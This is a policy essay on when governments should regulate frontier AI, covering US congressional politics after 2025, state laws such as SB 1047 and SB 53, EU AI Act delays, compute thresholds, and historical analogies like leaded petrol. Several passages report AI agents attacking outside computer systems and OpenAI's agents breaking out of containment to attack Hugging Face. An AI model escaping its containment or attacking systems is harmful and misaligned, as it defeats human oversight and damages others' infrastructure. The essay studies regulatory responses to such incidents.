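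In 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress turned to preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, recounts that the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. After an attempt to add a ban to the defence bill failed, the White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge the states' laws. Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman promoting her own bill, but the votes are on the public record.

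The window had closed only in Washington. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, New York passed one too, and Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers. Even Congress passed a narrow law in April 2025 that bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That harm was easy to understand, and hardly anyone would defend it.

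### The alarm of September 2026

The Great American AI Act, which Trahan drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte in June 2026, combined safety rules for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A commission of House Democrats rejected it the day it came out, hoping for a better chance to pass a stronger law later. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said the commission would have its own plan ready by the end of the year, for use if Democrats won the House (Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026).

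Trahan and Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the three-year ban. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). House committees had approved 11 of them over the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of those 11, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

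Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI then warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. These warnings and the AI agents' attacks on outside computer systems gave the existing bills new momentum. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their year-old bill for federal testing of advanced AI. They wrote that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Lieu promoted a bill with Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the government order a shutdown.

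Republican Senator John Kennedy had a narrower kill-switch bill that left companies in control of the switch. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which skips debate but can be blocked by any one senator. Kennedy said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

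The main obstacle was political. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump had called the danger a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz was working on a bill without the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, who opposed light regulation and any weak federal standard that overrode state laws. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

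In 2023, legislators had a problem to address and some political will, but no proposal. There were more than enough proposals in September 2026, but the people who controlled floor votes and the veto didn't want to enact them.

### After the midterms

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They could hold up to 56 Senate seats, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). With 56, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican votes to reach 67 if every senator votes, as well as two-thirds of the House.

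Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) says any AI bill faces steep odds while Trump is president. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks the odds are much better than most people assume, because Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass every year, or a crisis could overcome the president's opposition.

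The veto could also push Congress towards a weak bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a chance for light regulation that Trump would sign, but Hashim fears that a weak law would block a stronger one.

AI also became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). His plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Hickenlooper wants the next leader to have an AI plan on the first day and to consider a ban on self-improving AI.

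Whether to create a new committee is now debated too (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Hickenlooper's letter suggests a Senate select committee, which Senator Ben Ray Luján had already requested in September (Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Such a committee could coordinate work that is now spread across many committees, but its members could also spend much of their available time educating themselves, as senators did in 2023.

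On December 1, Trahan outlined a stronger FRONTIER Act that would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government order a company to fix or pause a dangerous model. Trahan wrote that the original safety requirements had once seemed the most a Republican Congress would accept and were now "table stakes". Three days later, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats were still making the case for action before they take over in January.

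### What closed for good and what only moved

Most of what failed in September was only postponed. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, but their sponsors can introduce the same text again. Cantwell is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz, so a strict bill may get a better hearing there than it would have in the autumn.

Postponement still has a downside, because AI models keep improving in the meantime. If the recent trend in *TasteVal* continued for the 110 days from September 15 to January 3, the best models would more than double how efficiently they use computing power for experiments. If a binding law has to wait for a new president in January 2029, the delay since September will be 28 months.

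Missing the 2023 opening did more permanent damage. Congress can still regulate future models, but it can't recall the open-weight models that developers have released since then or recover the test results that companies would have reported under Biden's order.

The midterms also closed a window for opponents of regulation. From January, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws will no longer control either chamber. A shorter ban could return in exchange for Republican votes. Its length would matter a great deal, because a three-year ban starting in early 2027 would cover most of the period in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become more valuable to a company than all its human programmers.

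### Money, dependence and false alarms

Industry money is the most visible force against new rules. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. This money can frighten legislators, although Trahan argues that candidates who promised AI rules won in the midterms.

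Some companies now ask for regulation, and legislators who suspect their motives could reject a useful rule because a company supports it. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), Wimbish and Dayen suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are investing so much. They also ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

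Economic dependence on AI may prove harder to overcome than lobbying. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI down. Investors were also worried about returns on the enormous sums companies had invested, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to politics. But the more savings and jobs depend on AI, the more voters a slowdown would hurt, and Downs expected enthusiasm for reform to fade when many people stood to lose from it.

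False alarms could also make people less willing to listen to warnings about AI. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share increased expected deaths by 12–29%. Political warnings differ from weather warnings because a law might prevent the disaster it was meant for, but false alarms could still have this effect in politics.

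In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. That period ends between March and September 2027, when the new Congress will be working on its first AI bills. If no such takeover has happened by then, opponents of the bills will say the warning was a false alarm, even if better security prevented it.

### Whether public support is growing

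If voters become more worried every year, advocates of regulation can wait. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

These are high levels, but a single poll can't show a trend. Hickok and Rotenberg cite a longer series from the Pew Research Center, in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Pew's surveys in between show that concern jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release and then leveled off. The share had already reached 52% in 2023 and was 50% in 2025.

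Concern about AI has lasted for at least three years, which is unusually long by the standards of the issue-attention cycle. Most of the extra support for gun control after Sandy Hook was gone within a year. Concern about AI may also be spreading among the young. The share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

The issue clearly affects votes more than it used to. In the midterm exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and the local results were mainly about data centres. Voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 ballot measures, and 76% of exit poll respondents opposed a new data centre in their community.

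A politician could reasonably read these results as a demand for cheaper electricity. Schumer named consumers' energy costs as one of his priorities for 2027. A law on data centres might satisfy many voters without addressing the risks that alarmed researchers in September, and it could use up the attention needed to pass a safety bill.

Waiting has helped in one respect. Between June and December, Trahan moved from a compromise that included a three-year ban on state laws to a plan to let the government pause models. But so far the only change is in what legislators are willing to propose, and whether they can enact those proposals depends on the veto.

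### Preparing bills and waiting for a warning shot

Some advocates expect Congress to act only after a frightening but limited accident, often called a warning shot. They want to write bills and explain them to legislators now, so that the bills are ready when one happens. Democrats and outside advocates want to use the committees Democrats will soon control in a similar way, to build support for action in case AI causes real harm.

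Past crises have revived stalled legislation, which is somewhat encouraging. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and it passed a law within a year and a half. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until the news about thalidomide revived it. Solender writes that most cooperation between the parties now follows a crisis, citing the laws Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

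Thalidomide also shows how a shock can change a bill. Kefauver had mainly wanted to lower drug prices. Congress dropped the price provisions and required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. A regulator had already kept it off the American market under the existing safety law.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) found that American state legislators introduced 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. Republican-controlled legislatures passed 75% more laws that loosened gun restrictions, while Democratic-controlled ones did not pass significantly more laws in either direction. After an AI accident, one party might similarly want to restrict developers while the other wants to build stronger AI for defence.

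It may not even be clear whether an event was an AI accident. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and others, and Van Hollen's plan cited recent cyber disruptions as a reason to act. According to the Associated Press, the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. A bill that relied on the outages would lose support if a later investigation confirmed that AI was not involved.

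The September alarm was a partial test of the strategy. AI agents had attacked real computer systems, and several bills were ready, some with sponsors from both parties. Three months later, none has become law. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so it is too early to call this a failure, but having a bill ready was not enough while the president and the Speaker were opposed. A larger accident might change their minds, but it would also do more harm. The accident that worries researchers most, a loss of control over AI, might leave nobody able to legislate afterwards.

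Even a well-timed shock can lead to a bad law. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that legislators rushing to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act adopted ideas that reformers had been promoting for years, although research had already suggested they didn't work. Preparing a bill in advance therefore helps only if critics have had time to test it. Public hearings in 2027 could give them that chance, even if Trump vetoes every resulting bill.

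### Claims that the window is closing

People have warned before that time to pass AI laws was running out. In October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within 18 months because the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". When that deadline passed at the end of April 2026, California and New York had enacted laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not. Five months later, AI was back at the top of the agenda in Washington.

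Everett and Gold made a narrower claim in September 2026, that the window was essentially shut until the midterms, and they were right. Within weeks of their article, Hashim thought the window was wide open. Claims about a particular session of Congress have held up better than claims about AI policy as a whole, because they can rely on scheduled recesses instead of predicting public attention. Advocates on every side also have a reason to say time is short, since it gets people to act. Londono's claim of a "unique opportunity" for light regulation is an example.

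If windows reopen, the calculation for waiting changes. Suppose an open window closes at rate $h$ a month and a closed one reopens at rate $g$. The chance that a window open today is open in $t$ months is

$$P(t) = \frac{g + h\,e^{-(g+h)t}}{g+h}$$

The federal window was open for about 18 months, from Altman's hearing in May 2023 to the 2024 election, and then shut for about 22 months, until September 2026. One opening and one closing are very little evidence, but they suggest a monthly closing rate of $h = 1/18$, or 5.6%, and a monthly reopening rate of $g = 1/22$. This closing rate is almost twice the one in the worked example.

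| Case from the worked example | Longest wait if the window never reopens | Longest wait if it can reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Certain answer, no repeal | about 16 months | no limit |
| Evidence right 80% of the time, no repeal | about 10 months | about 14 months |
| Certain answer, repeal at a total cost of 10 | about 3 months | about 3 months |

The top row has no limit because the chance of an open window never falls below 45%, and waiting is worthwhile if that chance is at least 40%. Reopening makes no difference in the bottom row, since the government shouldn't wait long enough for a closed window to reopen.

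The formula covers only whether Congress can act when the wait ends, and leaves out any harm during the wait. The window's most recent closure lasted 22 months, longer than the entire 18-month takeoff in Lifland and colleagues' example.

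## What goes wrong when rules come too early or too late

Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, but the European Union, several American states and the Biden administration have all made rules for AI since 2023. They or their successors have already postponed, replaced or revoked many of those rules. Late rules for AI are harder to study than early ones because the harm that earlier action would have prevented may not have happened yet. The best evidence about late rules comes from older products such as leaded petrol.

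### Thresholds that training methods overtook

Any rule for frontier AI must define which models it covers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined them by the computing power used to train them and set the threshold at $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, more than any model known at the time had used. In 2024, California's legislature used the same threshold in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research linked this amount of computing power to catastrophic risk. Most supporters saw the threshold as a rough way to cover the models that would come after GPT-4.

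If leading models use $C$ operations today and that number doubles every $d$ months, they will reach a threshold $T$ after

$$t = d\log_2\frac{T}{C}$$

months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of the threshold. With a doubling time of 10 months, the trend that Rasser and Wolf cited, leading models should have reached the threshold after 23 months, in February 2025. That was the month xAI released Grok 3, which did.

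A threshold based on training compute can cover the largest models and still miss dangerous ones. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and does better the longer it reasons. Such a threshold doesn't count the computing power used for this reasoning. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that could beat many frontier models at programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered o1-mini.

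Training also became harder to measure. Developers used to spend about 99% of a model's training budget on teaching it to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers thought later stages of training took 10–20% of the total. A regulator has to decide whether to count failed training runs and whether to count the computing power that another model used to write the training data. Companies can exploit these decisions to stay just below the regulatory threshold.

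Developers also need less computing power each year to get the same result. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the amount halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take a tenth of that in 27 months. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more ordinary models as companies spend more, while models as capable as those it was meant to catch fall below it.

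The EU set its threshold at $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American one. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models were above the American threshold and around 15 were between the two. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often keep their compute figures secret. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, so the EU rule depends less on choosing the right number.

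### Rules that nobody was ready to apply

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The Act imposes many of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, education and credit. It describes these duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to have complied.

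The standards came late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI because companies were about to face duties in August 2026 without an agreed way of meeting them. It moved the deadline for standalone systems to December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline for standalone systems. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money that others saved by betting on a delay,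 which gives all of them a reason to prepare late next time.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the EU only gave itself more time. The last high-risk rules are due to apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although legislators added them after the original proposal. For the most powerful models, the Act adds four broad duties (testing models, reducing risks, reporting incidents and maintaining cybersecurity), and a voluntary code of practice supplies the details. The EU finished the code much faster than the standards bodies finished their work. The high-risk rules may therefore have run into trouble less because they started early than because they depended on detailed standards being ready by a fixed date.

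Colorado had similar trouble with its May 2024 law on discrimination by AI, the first broad one in any state. The law would have required companies to assess the AI systems they used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and to prevent discriminatory results. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators couldn't agree on amendments and postponed it to June 30. In April 2026, xAI challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026).

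Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and the governor signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. The new law takes effect in January 2027. It drops the assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination, but people who lose out from an automated decision can still get an explanation, correct their data and ask for a human review.

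Colorado gave up on its original law, an early rule, before it ever applied. As a result, nobody learned from experience whether the law's central duty would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

### What early rules cost companies

Even the AI Act's cost to Colorado's own government was uncertain. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* quotes the state's budget director, who expected $2.5–5 million a year, and the governor, who thought it could reach $6 million.

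Estimates for European companies differed far more. In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Center had taken its cost figures from other researchers, who objected that it had applied them far too widely. They argued that most AI systems aren't high-risk and that many companies already did some of what the Act would require. The high-risk rules still don't apply, so nobody can check either side's claims against experience.

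Such estimates leave out a problem that Amodei has found with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which is that a rigid list of requirements becomes outdated. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy when this happens, but under a statute, a company's safety staff would have to keep doing the useless work until legislators changed the law.

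### The executive order that lasted 15 months

Biden's order was in force for 448 days before President Trump revoked it. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report on their largest models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but it never finalized the rule.

Parts of the order survived its revocation. The Trump administration kept the government's AI testing institute and renamed it CAISI, and states continued to use the order's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The revocation ended the reporting duty, which was producing evidence, but left in use a threshold that was already out of date.

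Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI after campaigning against it, and he could do so because Biden had issued it alone. Nobody had shown by then that the order was a mistake. An early rule can fail this way even when it suits the danger well, and this risk is separate from that of choosing the wrong target.

### Whether waiting improved California's law

SB 1047 is an unusually direct test of waiting, because California rejected this strict bill and passed another bill on the same subject a year later. In his veto message, Governor Newsom (2024) wrote that covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large one. He wrote that regulation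 had to rest on evidence about where AI was heading, but he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, used their recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on both (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

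| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition besides large-scale training | Training cost over $100 million | Developer's revenue over $500 million a year | Developer's revenue over $500 million a year | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
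| Independent audits | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Covers loss of control over AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 does nothing to address Newsom's first objection. It keeps the threshold based on computing power and exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, even if their models are dangerous. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to propose a remedy if these smaller companies began to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that provision.

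Other changes do look like the result of learning. SB 53 was the first of these bills to list loss of control among the dangers, and it requires companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

Lobbying also explains part of the difference. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the industry. They added compulsory audits in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also reduced the number of employees the law protects if they report dangers. New York's legislators dropped audits too, along with a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk.

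CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". After California settled on disclosure, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their bills the same way. If so, a modest early law can limit the laws that follow it, much as Hashim fears at the federal level. But the effect has limits, since Illinois restored compulsory audits and California set standards for independent auditors in 2026, as reported in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

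SB 53 was soon tested when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and attacked Hugging Face. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. Under SB 1047, a model doing things no user had asked for would have counted if this clearly raised the risk of catastrophic harm. Lawyers could have argued about whether the attack met that condition, but Wiener says Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

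*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in that plan, because the law didn't require a report on one of the most alarming incidents of its first year. The guide says California will need to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

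The year's wait produced a law that covered one more danger and that the governor would sign, but it dropped most of the duties in SB 1047 that would have constrained developers. The wait seems to have done little damage, since no known catastrophe happened in the meantime, though that is partly luck. Colorado's experience suggests that the strictest parts of SB 1047 might not have survived until they took effect.

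### Leaded petrol and asbestos

Late regulation has a longer history. In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run better. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that the fuel could be a serious threat to public health. In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925.

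A government committee then had about seven months to investigate leaded petrol. In January 1926, it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, but that longer and wider use might show otherwise. It asked for the research to continue, but the government never funded it. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the industry, and hardly anyone independent was collecting the evidence people were waiting for.

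When the geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 how much lead people were absorbing, almost every American car already ran on leaded petrol, and refiners had built their plants around it. When the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in 1973, Ethyl, a leading producer of the lead additive, sued and delayed the rule until 1976.

The first rule with much effect on leaded petrol had a different aim, which was to protect catalytic converters, because lead ruins them. Most new cars from 1975 had these converters to reduce smog, so the EPA required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. The car industry, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed an alternative to it. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

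The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, which shows how much an earlier rule could have reduced exposure. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average, a loss that later rules could not reverse.

British factory inspectors described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not introduce dust controls until 1931, and then for only part of the industry. It banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. People kept dying long after the ban because the cancers asbestos causes can take decades to appear.

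AI companies, like the makers of leaded petrol, hold much of the evidence about their product, and a growing number of businesses depend on it. But government institutes and outside researchers already test AI, so they might detect a problem far sooner than anyone did with lead. An industry that has become essential can still delay the response, as Ethyl did even after evidence against leaded petrol had been published.

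### Amodei's claim that policy is a year behind

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that governments were becoming more willing to act on AI, but that their first measures were "at least a year out of step" with its progress. He thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, because nobody knew what form those risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as SB 53. By 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify requiring tests and letting governments block releases, as with aircraft.

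If rules written in 2024 would have been too early and governments were already a year late by mid-2026, the right time to write binding rules was around the middle of 2025. That leaves very little room for error. At that time, the House had just voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and California was about to add compulsory audits to SB 53 and then remove them.

Amodei gives no calculation for the figure of a year, and his company would gain from a law that suited its own practices. But the figure may be too low. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the White House responded in June with a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in spring 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, about two and a half years after the Mythos announcement.

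### How often early warnings prove false

Supporters of early regulation often cite *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a two-volume review by the European Environment Agency. Most of its case studies, including asbestos and leaded petrol, describe warnings that governments ignored for years. In the second volume (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, where a government acts against a danger that doesn't exist. They found 88 cases in the literature on regulation that somebody had called a false alarm, and checked whether each one really was.

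Only four cases qualified as false alarms. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others were measures against the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. In most of the remaining cases, the danger was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no government had regulated it. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms was a poor reason to avoid precaution.

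Four of the 88 complaints, or less than 5%, were about real false alarms, but that doesn't tell us what share of early rules are mistakes. Suppose governments had made 200 early rules, 40 of them mistakes, and critics had noticed only four of the mistakes while wrongly complaining about 84 other cases. The review would still have found four false alarms among 88 complaints, although a fifth of the rules were mistaken. It would have found the same if those four had been the only mistakes among 1,000 rules.

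The review could also miss mistakes because of how it defined them. A rule against a real but tiny danger isn't a false alarm by its definition, even if the rule costs far more than it saves. A ban also doesn't count while scientists still disagree, and it can prolong the disagreement by removing the product they would need to study. Products that were never developed because of a rule don't appear in the literature.

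The result is still worth taking seriously because many of the 88 examples came from critics of regulation, who had every incentive to pick convincing ones, and most of them failed under examination. The review is good evidence that people call too many warnings false, but weak evidence that early rules are nearly always right. Its long list of ignored warnings can't establish that either, since the agency chose those cases for their lessons about delay.

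Acting on a false alarm can harm people as well as waste money. About 45 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine before the government stopped the campaign, and researchers linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

### The evidence for costly rules

The best measurements of the harm rules do come from rules that weren't especially early. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. It estimates that the law drove out about a third of the apps and cut the number of new ones by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some that developers never launched might have become popular.

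The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law that followed the thalidomide disaster. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which didn't have the same requirements, so the law can't explain the whole decline.

A clearer case of an early rule is the American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land, which regulators adopted in 1973, before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. The ban restricted speed, although people on the ground objected to the noise. It would have applied even to a quiet supersonic airliner, so manufacturers had little reason to design one. Regulating an AI model by its computing power is the same mistake when the concern is what the model can do. Nobody can say how much was lost because of the ban, since the aircraft it discouraged don't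 exist. The harm from premature AI rules will be hard to measure for the same reason, even afterwards.

### How often governments undo early rules

The record for AI rules so far is quite different from that of the ban on supersonic flight, which lasted 52 years before President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. If early rules typically lasted that long, governments should be very reluctant to adopt them.

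| Measure | Adopted | First reversal | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | 15 months |
| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | Postponed, August 2025; replaced, May 2026 | 15 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | July 2024 | Postponed, July 2026 | 24 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | January 2025 | Abandoned, May 2025 | 4 months |
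| SB 53 | September 2025 | None so far | – |

SB 53 is only 14 months old, so it hasn't yet outlasted most of the others. The list is short and leaves out many minor state laws, but it counts against the idea that governments can't undo early AI rules. It also shows that rules are easiest to undo before they take effect, as with Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules, because nobody relies on them yet. The political scientist Eric Patashnik argued in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when people and companies have invested in the new arrangements. A testing law that had been running for five years, with licensed auditors and companies organised around it, would have many more defenders.

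Older laws are also less permanent than people often assume. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003 and rejected the common belief that such programmes last forever. A programme's survival depended heavily on how far the party balance in Congress had shifted since its creation. These were spending programmes, which Congress has to fund regularly. A regulation stays in force until somebody removes it, so it may well last longer.

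Easy repeal has a drawback that the worked example left out. There, a government could repeal a mistaken rule at a total cost of 10, which made acting now worth 34 and left only about five months in which waiting was better. But that assumed that governments repeal only their mistakes. Suppose that a change of government has a 50% chance of sweeping away a necessary rule before it does any good. Acting now is then worth only

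$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 10 = 14$$

and a government could reasonably wait for a certain answer for up to 35 months. If a rule passed later would be just as fragile, waiting is worth 20 instead of 40, and the limit is about 12 months. A law that both parties passed after clear evidence should be harder to sweep away than an executive order, so the right figure probably lies between the two.

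## Early measures that keep later choices open

Most of the early rules that governments abandoned imposed duties on developers before anyone knew which duties were right. Governments can also act early by preparing, for example by hiring testers, collecting evidence, agreeing on a trigger for later action, or giving a rule an expiry date. These measures are less burdensome than binding limits, but each takes time to set up and can fail for different reasons.

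### The ability to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

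A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later said the world might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). One company can stop by itself for a while, but the signers complained that any company or country that does so for long falls behind its competitors, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together.

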